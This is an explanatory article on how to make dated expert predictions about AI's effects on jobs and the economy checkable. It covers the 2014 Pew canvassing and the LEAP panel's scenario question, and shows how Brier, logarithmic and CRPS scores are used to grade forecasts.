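# Track records of dated expert predictions about AI's social and economic effects, and how to score them

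## What makes a dated prediction about AI checkable

A dated prediction is a claim that something will be true by, or not before, a stated time. Company heads, researchers, economists, employers and panels of invited experts have made many such predictions about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs, growth or daily life, and they disagree widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares his warning with an academic projection that AI will add just 1.5 per cent to the level of US output by 2035.

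A record of past predictions helps people judge how much weight to give the next one, but only if someone can tell on the due date whether each prediction came true, and often nobody can. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for a grant-making foundation, Muehlhauser (2019) examined the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from past exercises because many statements were too vague to judge, forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence, and most exercises offered nothing to compare the forecasts with.

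### The four parts

A checkable forecast has an event or quantity, a deadline, a probability or range, and resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding which observations would make the forecast true or false. A forecast "resolves" when the outcome is known and the criteria determine whether the forecast was true.

Vagueness about the event is the biggest obstacle to checking a prediction, even when the date is exact. Anyone can look up whether the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air reached 380 parts per million by 2000, as a forecaster predicted in 1972. Another forecast in Muehlhauser's collection, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can say whether it came true, because it doesn't specify how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable.

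A prediction that something will happen "within five years" has a definite deadline only if the date of the statement is on record. Otherwise, someone can repeat the prediction every January and keep pushing the deadline back.

The probability matters because the forecaster's confidence is part of the claim. Muehlhauser notes that getting half of one's predictions right is a poor showing for someone who was 90 per cent sure of each, but a fair one for someone who was 50 per cent sure. Words such as "possibly" and "likely" do not help much, since people use them for very different odds. When the forecast concerns a quantity, a range can express the forecaster's confidence. On their main questions, Karger and colleagues asked for a middle estimate, a low value with a 10 per cent chance that the outcome would fall below it, and a high value with a 10 per cent chance that the outcome would exceed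 it.

Resolution criteria take the most work. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a public forecasting website, tell question writers to define every term, name a data source that will still exist when the question is resolved, cover borderline cases, and say what happens if the source stops publishing. They also use psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a true clairvoyant could read the question and say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, so Metaculus suggests breaking it into questions that pass, such as whether the US will, before 2050, lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of countries by annual output.

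The survey by Karger and colleagues includes a good example of a checkable question. They asked what the US unemployment rate will be at the beginning of 2030, defined who counts as unemployed, named the official data series that will settle the question, and told respondents what to enter if the question stopped making sense, for instance because nobody was working or looking for work. Another question, on the share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI, depends on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If the bank's researchers do not repeat the study, a panel of experts will choose a substitute. Despite this care, a question about wealth referred to the richest tenth of individuals while its notes referred to households, a mistake the researchers acknowledge in a footnote.

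Most public statements about AI don't take this form. An invented example, dated January 2021, is "AI will take over customer service within five years." The table compares this statement with the four parts and shows one possible repair.

| Part | The statement | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event or quantity | "Take over customer service", with no country, no share of the work and no test of "take over" | The number of customer service representatives employed in the US falls by more than half |
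| Deadline | January 2026 | The count for May 2025, set against the count for May 2020 |
| Probability or range | None | 30 per cent |
| Resolution criteria | None | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual count by occupation; if the Bureau redefines the occupation, the closest successor category |

The original gives a deadline but names a topic instead of an event, and it lacks the other elements of a checkable prediction. Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast can still count as true or false when every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict, but reasonable readings of "take over" could easily lead to different ones.

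The repaired version is a narrower claim than the one people heard. Software could answer most customers' questions while companies kept their staff for the rest, or the staff count could halve because companies moved their call centres abroad. A measurable stand-in can also drift further over time from what people care about. The forum essay *types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that relies on an organisation's reports, where the organisation changes its methods or leadership before the question falls due.

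### Capability, adoption and effect

The customer-service statement also doesn't specify whether it predicts capability (what AI systems can do), adoption (how widely people and firms use them) or effect (what that use changes in jobs, prices, output or daily life).

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinctions and use them to explain why experts seem to contradict each other. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capable system will first exist, while economists typically forecast when the economy will change. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. The time between stages also varies widely. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after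 the first use of electricity, whereas OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that past gaps will hold for AI.

Each stage has its own evidence. In slides for a World Bank talk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists benchmarks (standard tests) for what models can do, controlled studies for whether a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the late stage, when organisations have rebuilt themselves around the technology. A result at one stage does not carry over to the next. As Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' work does not consist of answering bar exam questions. Even adoption can look large or small depending on the measure. According to his slides, 40 per cent of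 US adults use generative AI, but it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Customer service shows how much care it takes to separate what AI can do from whether firms use it. Karger and colleagues wrote three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, a company that adds AI to its customer service team can expect it to resolve most complaints. In the moderate one, a company can probably replace nearly the whole team successfully, provided its customers do not object to AI in principle. In the rapid one, no human in a call centre or support chat can outperform AI. All three describe capability, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep firms from using what exists. A capability counted only if a system could do the work about as reliably as human professionals, at a computing cost no higher than a professional's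 pay for the same time.

A forecast about jobs or growth has to get all three stages right. Karger and colleagues call such forecasts "unavoidably, joint forecasts" about what AI can do and how it spreads through the economy, and the forecaster must then add what the spread will do to employment or output. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will be able to handle most customer enquiries by the deadline, a 50 per cent chance that most firms will use it if so, and a 50 per cent chance of heavy job losses if they do. The chance of all three is 20 per cent, but a speaker who is thinking mainly about the first step can easily state the last with the same confidence. If the job losses do not arrive, that outcome alone does not show which step failed, because the forecaster may have been right about the technology and wrong about how firms would respond.

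### Why effects are the hardest to check

A test score can settle most questions about AI's capabilities, and a decent survey can settle most questions about its adoption. Measuring AI's effects also requires estimating what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If the number of customer service staff halves, for example, some of those jobs might have moved to cheaper countries or disappeared in a recession anyway. Estimates of how many can vary greatly with the method used.

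*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimate of AI's effect can depend on what the comparison accounts for. Like many studies, it compares occupations whose tasks language models could affect, called exposed occupations, with others such as construction, before and after ChatGPT's release. In monthly US records of unemployment insurance claims, the release appeared to have had a large effect on exposed workers. That effect was no longer distinguishable from zero after the analysis allowed for exposed jobs being more sensitive to interest rates, which had begun to rise eight months earlier. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations had been climbing since early 2022. November 2022 also does not cleanly separate "before AI" from "after AI", since the models were improving steadily on both sides of it. Insurance records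 miss new graduates, many of whom cannot claim, and other researchers have reported the worst damage in this group. In a separate set of LinkedIn profiles, however, the graduating classes from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that gap also opened before ChatGPT.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a study that finds no job losses as proof that there were none. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large an effect such a finding could miss. American workers reported that generative AI saved them between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of their working hours. Meng and Chen calculated how employment would change if employers had turned all of that saved time into fewer jobs, then re-estimated two published comparisons that had found no clear decline. Neither could rule out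 this extreme case, though one came close, since its data allowed a response of up to 0.39 on a scale where full conversion of saved time into lost employment is 0.36. The calculation assumes, among other things, that all occupations respond alike. Still, at the present intensity of use, "no detectable effect" is weaker evidence against job losses than it sounds.

Asking employers does not solve the problem, because a company's stated reason for a layoff does not show what it would have done without AI. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas of more than 180,000 corporate job losses linked to AI since May 2023, 112,000 of them in 2026, and calls the evidence patchy. Frank and colleagues describe the suspicion that some cuts are "AI washing", in which managers blame AI for layoffs caused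 by over-hiring or poor results.

Forecasters who want to isolate AI's share face the same gap in advance. Karger and colleagues report that, under rapid AI progress, economists expect about 10 million American jobs to be lost to AI by 2050. The economists' middle forecast for labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, was 55.0 per cent in the rapid scenario and 59.2 per cent in the slow one, and the researchers multiplied the difference by the adult population to get the number of jobs. They caution that this is the effect of moving between scenarios, not a cleanly identified effect of AI. At most one of the scenarios will happen, so no future statistic can confirm the difference between them. The researchers therefore asked for forecasts of the participation rate itself, which can be checked against official figures whatever moved it, although a correct forecast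 will not show what AI did.

### Judging the forecaster

A forecast that comes true may deserve no credit if it was easy to make. Muehlhauser's example is a prediction that world population will be above 5 billion in ten years. A baseline forecast is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster should be able to beat. A base rate is how often similar claims or events have come true, and it gives a starting point before anyone looks at the details of a new claim. A superforecaster is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those Karger and colleagues surveyed qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

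People act on dated predictions long before the dates arrive. A budget office has to assume some rate of labour force participation, since it affects how many people pay tax on wages. The economists' middle forecast for 2050 is 58.3 per cent overall and 55.0 per cent under rapid AI progress, a difference of about nine million people at today's population. Lawmakers have to choose which stage to watch, and Sarma and colleagues advise that safety rules should follow capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it, while labour and education policy can follow measured effects.

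A wrong date can harm individuals most when it affects decisions about training. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. This was a forecast about capability, but a medical school that followed his advice about jobs would also have had to assume that hospitals would adopt the software, and need fewer radiologists as a result, before its next students qualified.

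## Why expert panels often ask questions that no outcome can settle

Hinton's advice about radiologists concerned one occupation, but in the winter of 2013–14 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts a much broader question about AI and jobs, with 2025 as the deadline. Nobody can say whether the experts were right, even though the deadline has passed.

### The 2014 canvassing

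Pew Research Center published the results in August 2014 in *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, by Aaron Smith, Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie. They had invited more than 12,000 people, using a list of experts from five earlier rounds, the mailing lists of internet researchers, and Pew's own list of people who follow technology closely. Of these, 2,551 answered at least one of eight questions, and 1,896, fewer than one in six of those invited, answered the question about jobs.

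About half of the respondents stayed anonymous, and 84 per cent said they were in North America. A third gave their main area of interest as "other". The published breakdown has no category for economists, though a few took part, including Google's chief economist, Hal Varian. Smith and colleagues were open about this and called the exercise a canvassing, meaning an opt-in collection of opinions that represents only those who answered.

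The prompt first stated that self-driving cars, digital agents and robots "are advancing rapidly". Respondents then had to decide whether "networked, automated, artificial intelligence (AI) applications and robotic devices" would "have displaced more jobs than they have created" by 2025. Forty-eight per cent answered yes and 52 per cent no. In Elon University's *Elon and Pew Research release report on the future of artificial intelligence*, Smith called this "an even split".

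### What the wording left open

Official occupational statistics count how many people do each kind of work, not which technology eliminated or created a job. Pew gave no rule for deciding that, and respondents differed widely in how they did it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, included shop assistants who lost work to online sales among the losses and people who manage companies' social media among the gains. Robert Cannon, an internet lawyer, mentioned the hardware-store employee who cut keys until a machine took over. That had already happened, and Pew set no starting date, so a respondent could count from 2014 or from the first factory robot.

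"Displaced" and "created" also imply a comparison with a world without the technology, which nobody can observe. One respondent, the policy analyst Marjory Blumenthal, expected automation's wider effects to be the hardest to predict and perhaps not strictly attributable to it. She noted that large economic shocks, such as the oil price rises of the 1970s, can dwarf the effects of technology.

Pew did not specify a country. JP Rangaswami, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, answered no but expected the effects to differ between economies, depending on how much each had invested in education and technology. The true answer could therefore be yes for one country and no for another. Pew also asked for a single yes or no covering factory robots, driverless cars and law-office software, which spread at different speeds and affect different workers.

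Panelists could answer "no" for quite different reasons. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that devices would be truly autonomous in time, a forecast about capability. The author Geoff Livingston thought the technology might be ready before people were, a forecast about adoption. Vint Cerf of Google expected technology to create more jobs than it destroyed, as it had in the past, a forecast about effect. If AI had become far more capable than Clark expected without costing any jobs, his vote would have counted as correct even though his reason was wrong. John Markoff of the New York Times complained that Pew had not offered the answer he believed in, that the matter was too hard to predict.

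Smith and colleagues blurred the question further by describing the 48 per cent as expecting robots and digital agents to have displaced "significant numbers" of workers. That is a claim about jobs lost, whereas the prompt concerned losses minus gains. Many of those who answered no also expected machines to take over a lot of existing work, so both groups could have looked at the same labour market in 2025 and concluded they were right.

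### Why 48 per cent is not a probability

Pew correctly reported the split as shares of respondents. It did not ask them for probabilities, so the split does not mean that they saw a 48 per cent chance of net job losses. Suppose everyone who answered yes put the probability of net losses at 50 per cent or more, and everyone who answered no put it at 50 per cent or less. If every yes respondent thought the probability was 50 per cent and every no respondent thought it was zero, the average would be 24 per cent (0.48 × 50 + 0.52 × 0). If every yes respondent thought it was 100 per cent and every no respondent thought it was 50 per cent, the average would be 74 per cent (0.48 × 100 + 0.52 × 50). The published split is consistent with any average from 24 to 74 per cent.

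The split also doesn't commit the panel to a direction. The larger side led by about 76 people, so about 38 changes of mind would have erased the lead, and more than 10,000 of those invited had not answered. Whether 2025 had brought obvious net job losses or obvious net gains, about half the panel would have been right. A 90–10 vote would have given the group a position that could turn out wrong. Probabilities near one half are respectable forecasts when a person gives many of them, because others can check how often the events happen, but Pew collected only one vote from each person on this question.

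Some individuals did make predictions that could be checked. Fred Baker, an engineer at Cisco, did not think the human race could "retire en masse by 2025". He was right, but the forecast was too safe to deserve much credit.

Neither Pew nor Elon appears to have published an assessment of the 2025 forecasts since the deadline passed. They did review earlier forecasts in *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020), which covers eight topics from canvassings between 2005 and 2011 that asked about life in 2020. They described what had happened since, interviewed some of the original respondents, and judged many of the forecasts "on the mark", but they did not score any.

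The wording of the old questions would have made them difficult to score. In 2009–10, 81 per cent of respondents agreed that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence. Vogels and colleagues conceded that intelligence is a "nebulous" concept, and they cited a research review that gave some support to each side. Another statement, which 56 per cent accepted, was that by 2020 few lines would divide professional from personal time, "and that's OK". Anyone who expected the blurring but disliked it had no correct answer to give. Several of the follow-up interviews were with people whose views had held up well, so they help explain how those people reasoned but don't show how often the panel was right.

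### A later panel and its scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that began in 2025, to avoid these problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complained that public debates about AI rarely produce precise, falsifiable forecasts. They planned to settle most of their questions with published data, but no data series measures the general level of AI progress, so they tried a different method for that.

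Murphy and colleagues wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030, similar to those in the later economists' survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid one, an AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel, and automated researchers finish in days or months what used to take years. The moderate scenario lies between the two. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. In December 2030 the institute will poll the panel, or another with a similar mix of experts, and the vote will settle the question.

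This metaprediction question asks forecasters what a later panel will say. The average expert answered 23 per cent for the rapid scenario and 28 per cent for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues reported the first figure as a "23% chance" of a world that most closely matched the rapid scenario.

Two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, objected. The original complaint, in Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), was that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. For example, forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, yet LEAP offered no slower scenario. Respondents might therefore have taken the slow scenario as the least progress possible and raised their expectations to fit.

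One of the LEAP researchers replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, since the slow scenario would still be the closest, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The slow scenario does look less demanding on software now. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a human expert about three hours with 80 per cent success. But even on that reading of "best matching", a vote for "slow" can come from someone who expects dishwasher robots or from someone who expects no progress at all. Only a trial of a second wording could show whether the scenarios also pulled answers upwards.

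Bouchard later added the more basic objection that a predicted vote share is not a probability. An election model that predicts a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote may put the chance of victory at 70 or 90 per cent, and the vote share alone doesn't show which. Bouchard also gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0 or 100, so someone who thinks an eruption is a toss-up has no natural way to express that.

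The pseudonymous writer titotal analysed the problem in a follow-up post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. The body of the white paper, its footnote and the survey itself each contained a different question, and the three had been mixed up. To see how much they differ, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance. The expert also thinks the panel as a group has a 90 per cent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. On a panel of 57, the expert expects 49 votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it is not.

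| Question | Where it appeared | The expert's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Body of the white paper | 23 per cent |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | Footnote | 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36 per cent |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid"? | The survey | (0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) ÷ 57 = 37 per cent |

The last answer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which according to titotal was the rule for this question, the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, about 21 votes or 37 per cent. Under absolute error it is the middle outcome, 13 votes or 23 per cent, which equals the expert's own probability only by coincidence. (The post gives 35 and 20 per cent, a slip in the arithmetic that doesn't affect the argument.)

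Converting a predicted vote share into a probability requires knowing how the respondent expected the panel to vote if progress was rapid and if it was not. If *s* is the predicted share, *h* the share expected to vote "rapid" when progress is rapid, and *l* the share expected to do so when it is not, the implied probability of rapid progress is (*s* − *l*) ÷ (*h* − *l*). With titotal's panel, *h* is 86 per cent and *l* just under 23 per cent, so an answer of 23 per cent would imply that rapid progress had almost no chance. If the respondent instead expected *h* to be 90 per cent and *l* to be 5 per cent, the same answer would imply a probability of 21 per cent. LEAP did not collect *h* or *l*, so nobody can convert its 23 per cent into a probability.

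Respondents may not even have answered the question they were asked. The scenarios ran to several pages, and the instructions were to select the one that "best represents your views", which is a different task from predicting other people's votes. One panellist, a superforecaster, later admitted that he had misread the question.

The institute accepted the point and in late 2025 changed its text to report that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies with the old wording are still online. Ezra Karger, a LEAP researcher, argued that the error did not greatly affect the white paper's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the whole paper, but noted that few of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general and that the scenario question was the one most likely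 to attract attention.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this confusion by defining artificial general intelligence and asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that it exists. The experts' median answer was 80 per cent. This is the probability of a defined event, although it combines a belief about the technology with a belief about the panel.

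### The case for predicting a panel

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the main argument for asking people to predict a vote instead of the outcome itself. Questions that resolve quickly and clearly are often of doubtful relevance, while those that matter most may take decades to resolve, or may never do so. Without timely results, forecasters can't learn from feedback and organisers can't pay them for accuracy.

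Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer to handle such questions with reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide people with strong forecasting records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median (middle) judgement. The scores are ready in days, even for a question about 2050. If the teams cannot collude and everyone takes the task seriously, each team's best prediction of the other's judgement is its own best estimate of the truth, so forecasters have a reason to make an honest effort. The researchers report that these scores have closely tracked accuracy against real outcomes, at least over short periods.

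They would credit such measures, which they call "imperfect proxies," only where they reduce noise or bias in the estimates or help predict measurable outcomes. The method also depends on the group having some accurate knowledge. If both teams share a mistake, it rewards forecasters for predicting that mistake.

LEAP's scenario question differs from this design in two ways that weaken the case for using it. Respondents predict a vote five years away, so they get no quick feedback, and the institute chose its experts for their standing in the field, not for a record of accurate forecasts. The later vote does have an advantage, because the panellists of 2030 will have seen what happened. Karger defended the question by arguing that even a stubborn panellist who would call any outcome "rapid" can usefully predict how colleagues will vote. titotal replied that one number can't separate a respondent's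 beliefs about AI progress from their beliefs about how the panel will vote. Someone who thinks rapid progress is a toss-up and trusts the panel could answer 50 per cent, but so could someone who thinks the panel votes at random.

titotal's solution was to ask several questions: the probability of each scenario, then the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then the share of panellists who will agree if the respondent turns out to be right. Only the last two can be scored, but the first records what the expert believes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a similar pairing, with a prediction of other forecasters' answers beside each long-range question.

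A question that nobody can score can still track changes in opinion, though not who was right, if the organisers label it as unscorable. Murphy and colleagues asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that runs from a leading brand of windscreen wiper to the rise of humans, and told respondents that the question would never be resolved because it was "inherently subjective". When they asked again nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10.

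### Rewriting the Pew question

In January 2014, Pew already had the tools to ask, "What is the probability that the average share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job will be lower in 2025 than in 2013, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics? If the Bureau changes its definitions and publishes no comparable figure, three labour economists from outside the panel will decide."

| Defect in the 2014 question | Repair | What the repair loses |
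|---|---|---|
| No measure of jobs displaced or created | Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | Gains and losses that cancel out, however large |
| No counterfactual | Comparison with 2013 | The cause, since a recession could also produce a yes |
| No country | United States | Everywhere else |
| AI, robots and other software together | No technology named | The subject of the original question |
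| No starting date | The 2013 average | Changes already complete by then |
| Yes or no | A probability | Some of the respondents' time |

The most serious loss is any measure of AI's role, and a companion question about occupations would recover a little of it. LEAP has one that could serve as a model. Murphy and colleagues listed 16 occupations in three groups, among them lawyers, electricians and customer service representatives, and asked how much employment in each group would change by 2028 and 2031. The forecasts will be checked against the Bureau's figures, using the closest broader category if an occupation disappears from them. Even this question had an error in its background notes, which gave respondents a blue-collar total of 4.53 million when the correct figure was 4.18 million. A fall in the number of customer service staff would be stronger evidence of AI's effect than a fall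 in overall employment, but it would not be conclusive.

Forecasters can also estimate the same outcome under different assumptions about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast was 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Pew could also have asked for two employment rates, but no outcome could have confirmed the difference between them, as with the economists' scenarios for 2050.

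Pew could have kept the causal claim only by asking respondents to predict a panel's judgment: "What is the probability that more than half of a group of 50 labour economists, polled in early 2026, will say that AI and robots have removed more American jobs than they have created since January 2014?" This question would resolve if Pew decided in advance how to choose the economists. But a respondent who expected heavy job losses would still have to give a low probability if they also expected economists to be slow to blame those losses on AI.

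## Scoring forecasts that state a probability, a number or a date

If Pew had asked for probabilities in 2014, it would still have needed a rule for scoring each answer once 2025 was over. Weather forecasters faced this problem first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He called this "playing the system" and proposed a score that would give them no reason to do it.

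Statisticians now call such a rule proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2007) gives the usual definition. A rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score than they would get by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if they would expect a worse score from any other answer.

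### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The worst possible score is 1. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln *p* if the event happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not, where ln is the natural logarithm. It has no upper limit. Lower is better for both scores.

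Suppose three people forecast whether the number of US customer service representatives would fall by more than half by a certain date, and it did not.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20 per cent | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Both scores put the three in the same order, but log loss penalises extreme overconfidence more heavily. Someone who had said 99 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for 90 per cent, while their log loss would double to 4.61. At 100 per cent the log loss is infinite, so one failed prediction made with certainty gives the forecaster an infinite average log loss, however good their other forecasts are.

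Anyone comparing published Brier scores should check the scale first. Brier added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including "no", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and the three people above would get 1.62, 0.50 and 0.08. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) halves the sum and puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. A person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5 on Brier's original scale but 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

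With more than two outcomes, the Brier and log scores can also rank forecasters differently. In MacKay's example, Brazil beat Ghana at football. One forecaster had given 55 per cent to a Brazil win, 45 to a draw and nothing to a defeat, and another had given 50, 30 and 20. The first is better on the log score, having given the win a higher probability. The second is better on the Brier score, which also penalises the first for putting 45 per cent on a draw. The same thing could happen with a question that offers slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI.

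### Why some rules reward exaggeration

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and states some probability *q*. Her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)². This is lowest, at 0.21, when she says 70 per cent. It worsens to 0.25 if she says 90 per cent and to 0.30 if she says 100 per cent. Her expected log loss is also lowest when she says 70 per cent, and rises from 0.61 to 0.76 if she says 90 per cent.

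Scoring a forecast by the absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) rewards overstated confidence. If a forecaster believes an event is 70 per cent likely and states a probability of *q*, her expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4*q*. That is 0.42 if she states 70 per cent and 0.30 if she states 100 per cent, so she does best by claiming to be certain. Counting how many calls a person got right has a similar flaw, since it gives 51 per cent and 99 per cent the same credit.

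In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but withdrew the claim after two readers objected. With a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, so it rewards exaggeration. With ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to what the forecaster believes.

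Prizes can also undo the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper score creates. MacKay's department at the University of York runs forecasting contests on football tournaments, and he warns that if only the winner gets a prize, the people in second and third place have a reason to make bold forecasts near the end and hope for luck. A bonus for passing a threshold has the same effect. Public reputation can work like a winner-takes-all prize when people remember whoever predicted a dramatic change early and forget the many who predicted one that never came.

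### Scoring a number

Forecasts of adoption rates or employment usually concern a quantity. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles these by treating a quantity as a long series of yes-or-no questions: will the figure be at or below 15 per cent, at or below 16 per cent, and so on. It adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y*

Here *x* is the outcome, *F*(*y*) is the forecaster's probability that the figure will be at or below *y*, and 1{*y* ≥ *x*} equals 1 when *y* is at or above *x* and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery write the score with a minus sign, but most users drop it so that lower is better.

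In an invented example, 10 per cent of firms use AI today, and the share has been rising by two points a year. Four people forecast the share three years from now, and it turns out to be 18 per cent.

| Forecast | CRPS, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Between 10 and 30 per cent, all values equally likely | 1.87 |
| Between 16 and 20 per cent, all values equally likely | 0.33 |
| Between 26 and 30 per cent, all values equally likely | 9.33 |
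| Exactly 22 per cent | 4.00 |

The first forecaster gave a 25 per cent chance that the share would be at or below 15 per cent. The share was higher, so that threshold adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to her score. She gave a 50 per cent chance that it would be at or below 20 per cent, which it was, so that threshold adds 0.25. Adding up every threshold between 10 and 30 gives 1.87. The second forecaster was equally accurate and more precise, so he scores better, while the third was precise but wrong. When a forecast is a single number, such as 22 per cent, the CRPS is the size of the error, so it can compare someone who gave a range with someone who didn't.

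Many surveys collect only a few points of the distribution, such as the low, middle and high values in the economists' survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) describe a rule that suits such answers in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. If the low value is meant to have a 10 per cent chance of being too high, the penalty is 0.1 for each point by which the outcome exceeds it and 0.9 for each point by which the outcome falls short. These penalties are reversed for the high value, and the penalty for the middle value is 0.5 per point in either direction. A forecast of 12, 20 and 28 per cent would receive a total penalty of 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.6 if the outcome were 18 per cent, and 16.1 if it were 35 per cent, which is outside the range.

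### Scoring a date

"By 2030" forecasts are the most common kind in public debate and the easiest to score badly, because people want a verdict before 2030. Asking forecasters for the probability that the event will happen by each of several years helps. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology point out that the CRPS for a date is the area under a graph of Brier scores, one for each possible deadline, so a scorer can grade the deadlines that have passed and wait for the rest.

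Suppose two people forecast when a majority of firms in some industry will use AI, and it happens in the fourth year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster: probability by end of year | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Late forecaster: probability by end of year | 2% | 8% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Early forecaster: Brier score | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
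| Late forecaster: Brier score | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

At the end of year three, the early forecaster's total penalty is 0.46 and the late forecaster's is 0.05. The early forecaster has been penalised for saying that the event would probably have happened by now, but not for giving it a 90 per cent chance by year five, because it may still happen by then. When the event happens in year four, the totals become 0.51 and 0.72, and the early forecaster moves ahead. If it had not happened by the end of year five, the totals would have been 1.91 and 0.42.

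Counting a forecast as a miss before its deadline distorts the result, giving the early forecaster a penalty of 0.81 for the year-five forecast with two years still to go. Leaving out every open forecast also distorts the result, because it favours people who expect things soon. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027 but cannot fail until the end of 2030, so until then every such prediction that has been settled is a success.

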